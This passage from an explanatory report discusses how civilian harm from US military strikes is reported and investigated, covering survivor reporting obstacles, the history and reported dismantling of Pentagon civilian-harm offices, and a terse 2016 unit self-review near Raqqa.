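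Razzo, who speaks fluent English and had contacts in the United States, spent months pressing the embassy and the military before they admitted the mistake. Khan told Democracy Now! that many survivors lacked a working phone. A better system would take reports in local languages, accept approximate times and compare each report with the munition's log, which would also help expose any false reports sent by an enemy. Reports of harm are most useful as a reason to stop and investigate. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because people rarely report strikes that hit the right target.

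### The American civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon had begun to build offices that might have run such a system. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL, 2025) traces them to a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered during the first Trump administration, out of concern about civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In 2022 the Biden administration responded to the findings by creating the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. The Pentagon also had a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

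CERL reported that, by March 2025, press accounts indicated Hegseth was moving to close both offices. In April 2026, Common Dreams said in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that he had overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce civilian harm, but it did not specify what remained of either office.

If no central office has the staff to investigate, the planned autonomous warfare command or its units would have to check their own strikes. Such checks can produce little, as in a case Hathaway and Khan describe. After a strike near Raqqa in December 2016, a special operations unit reviewed its own strikes in the area and reported that it had found no evidence of possible civilian casualties. The report was a single paragraph and gave no details of the video.
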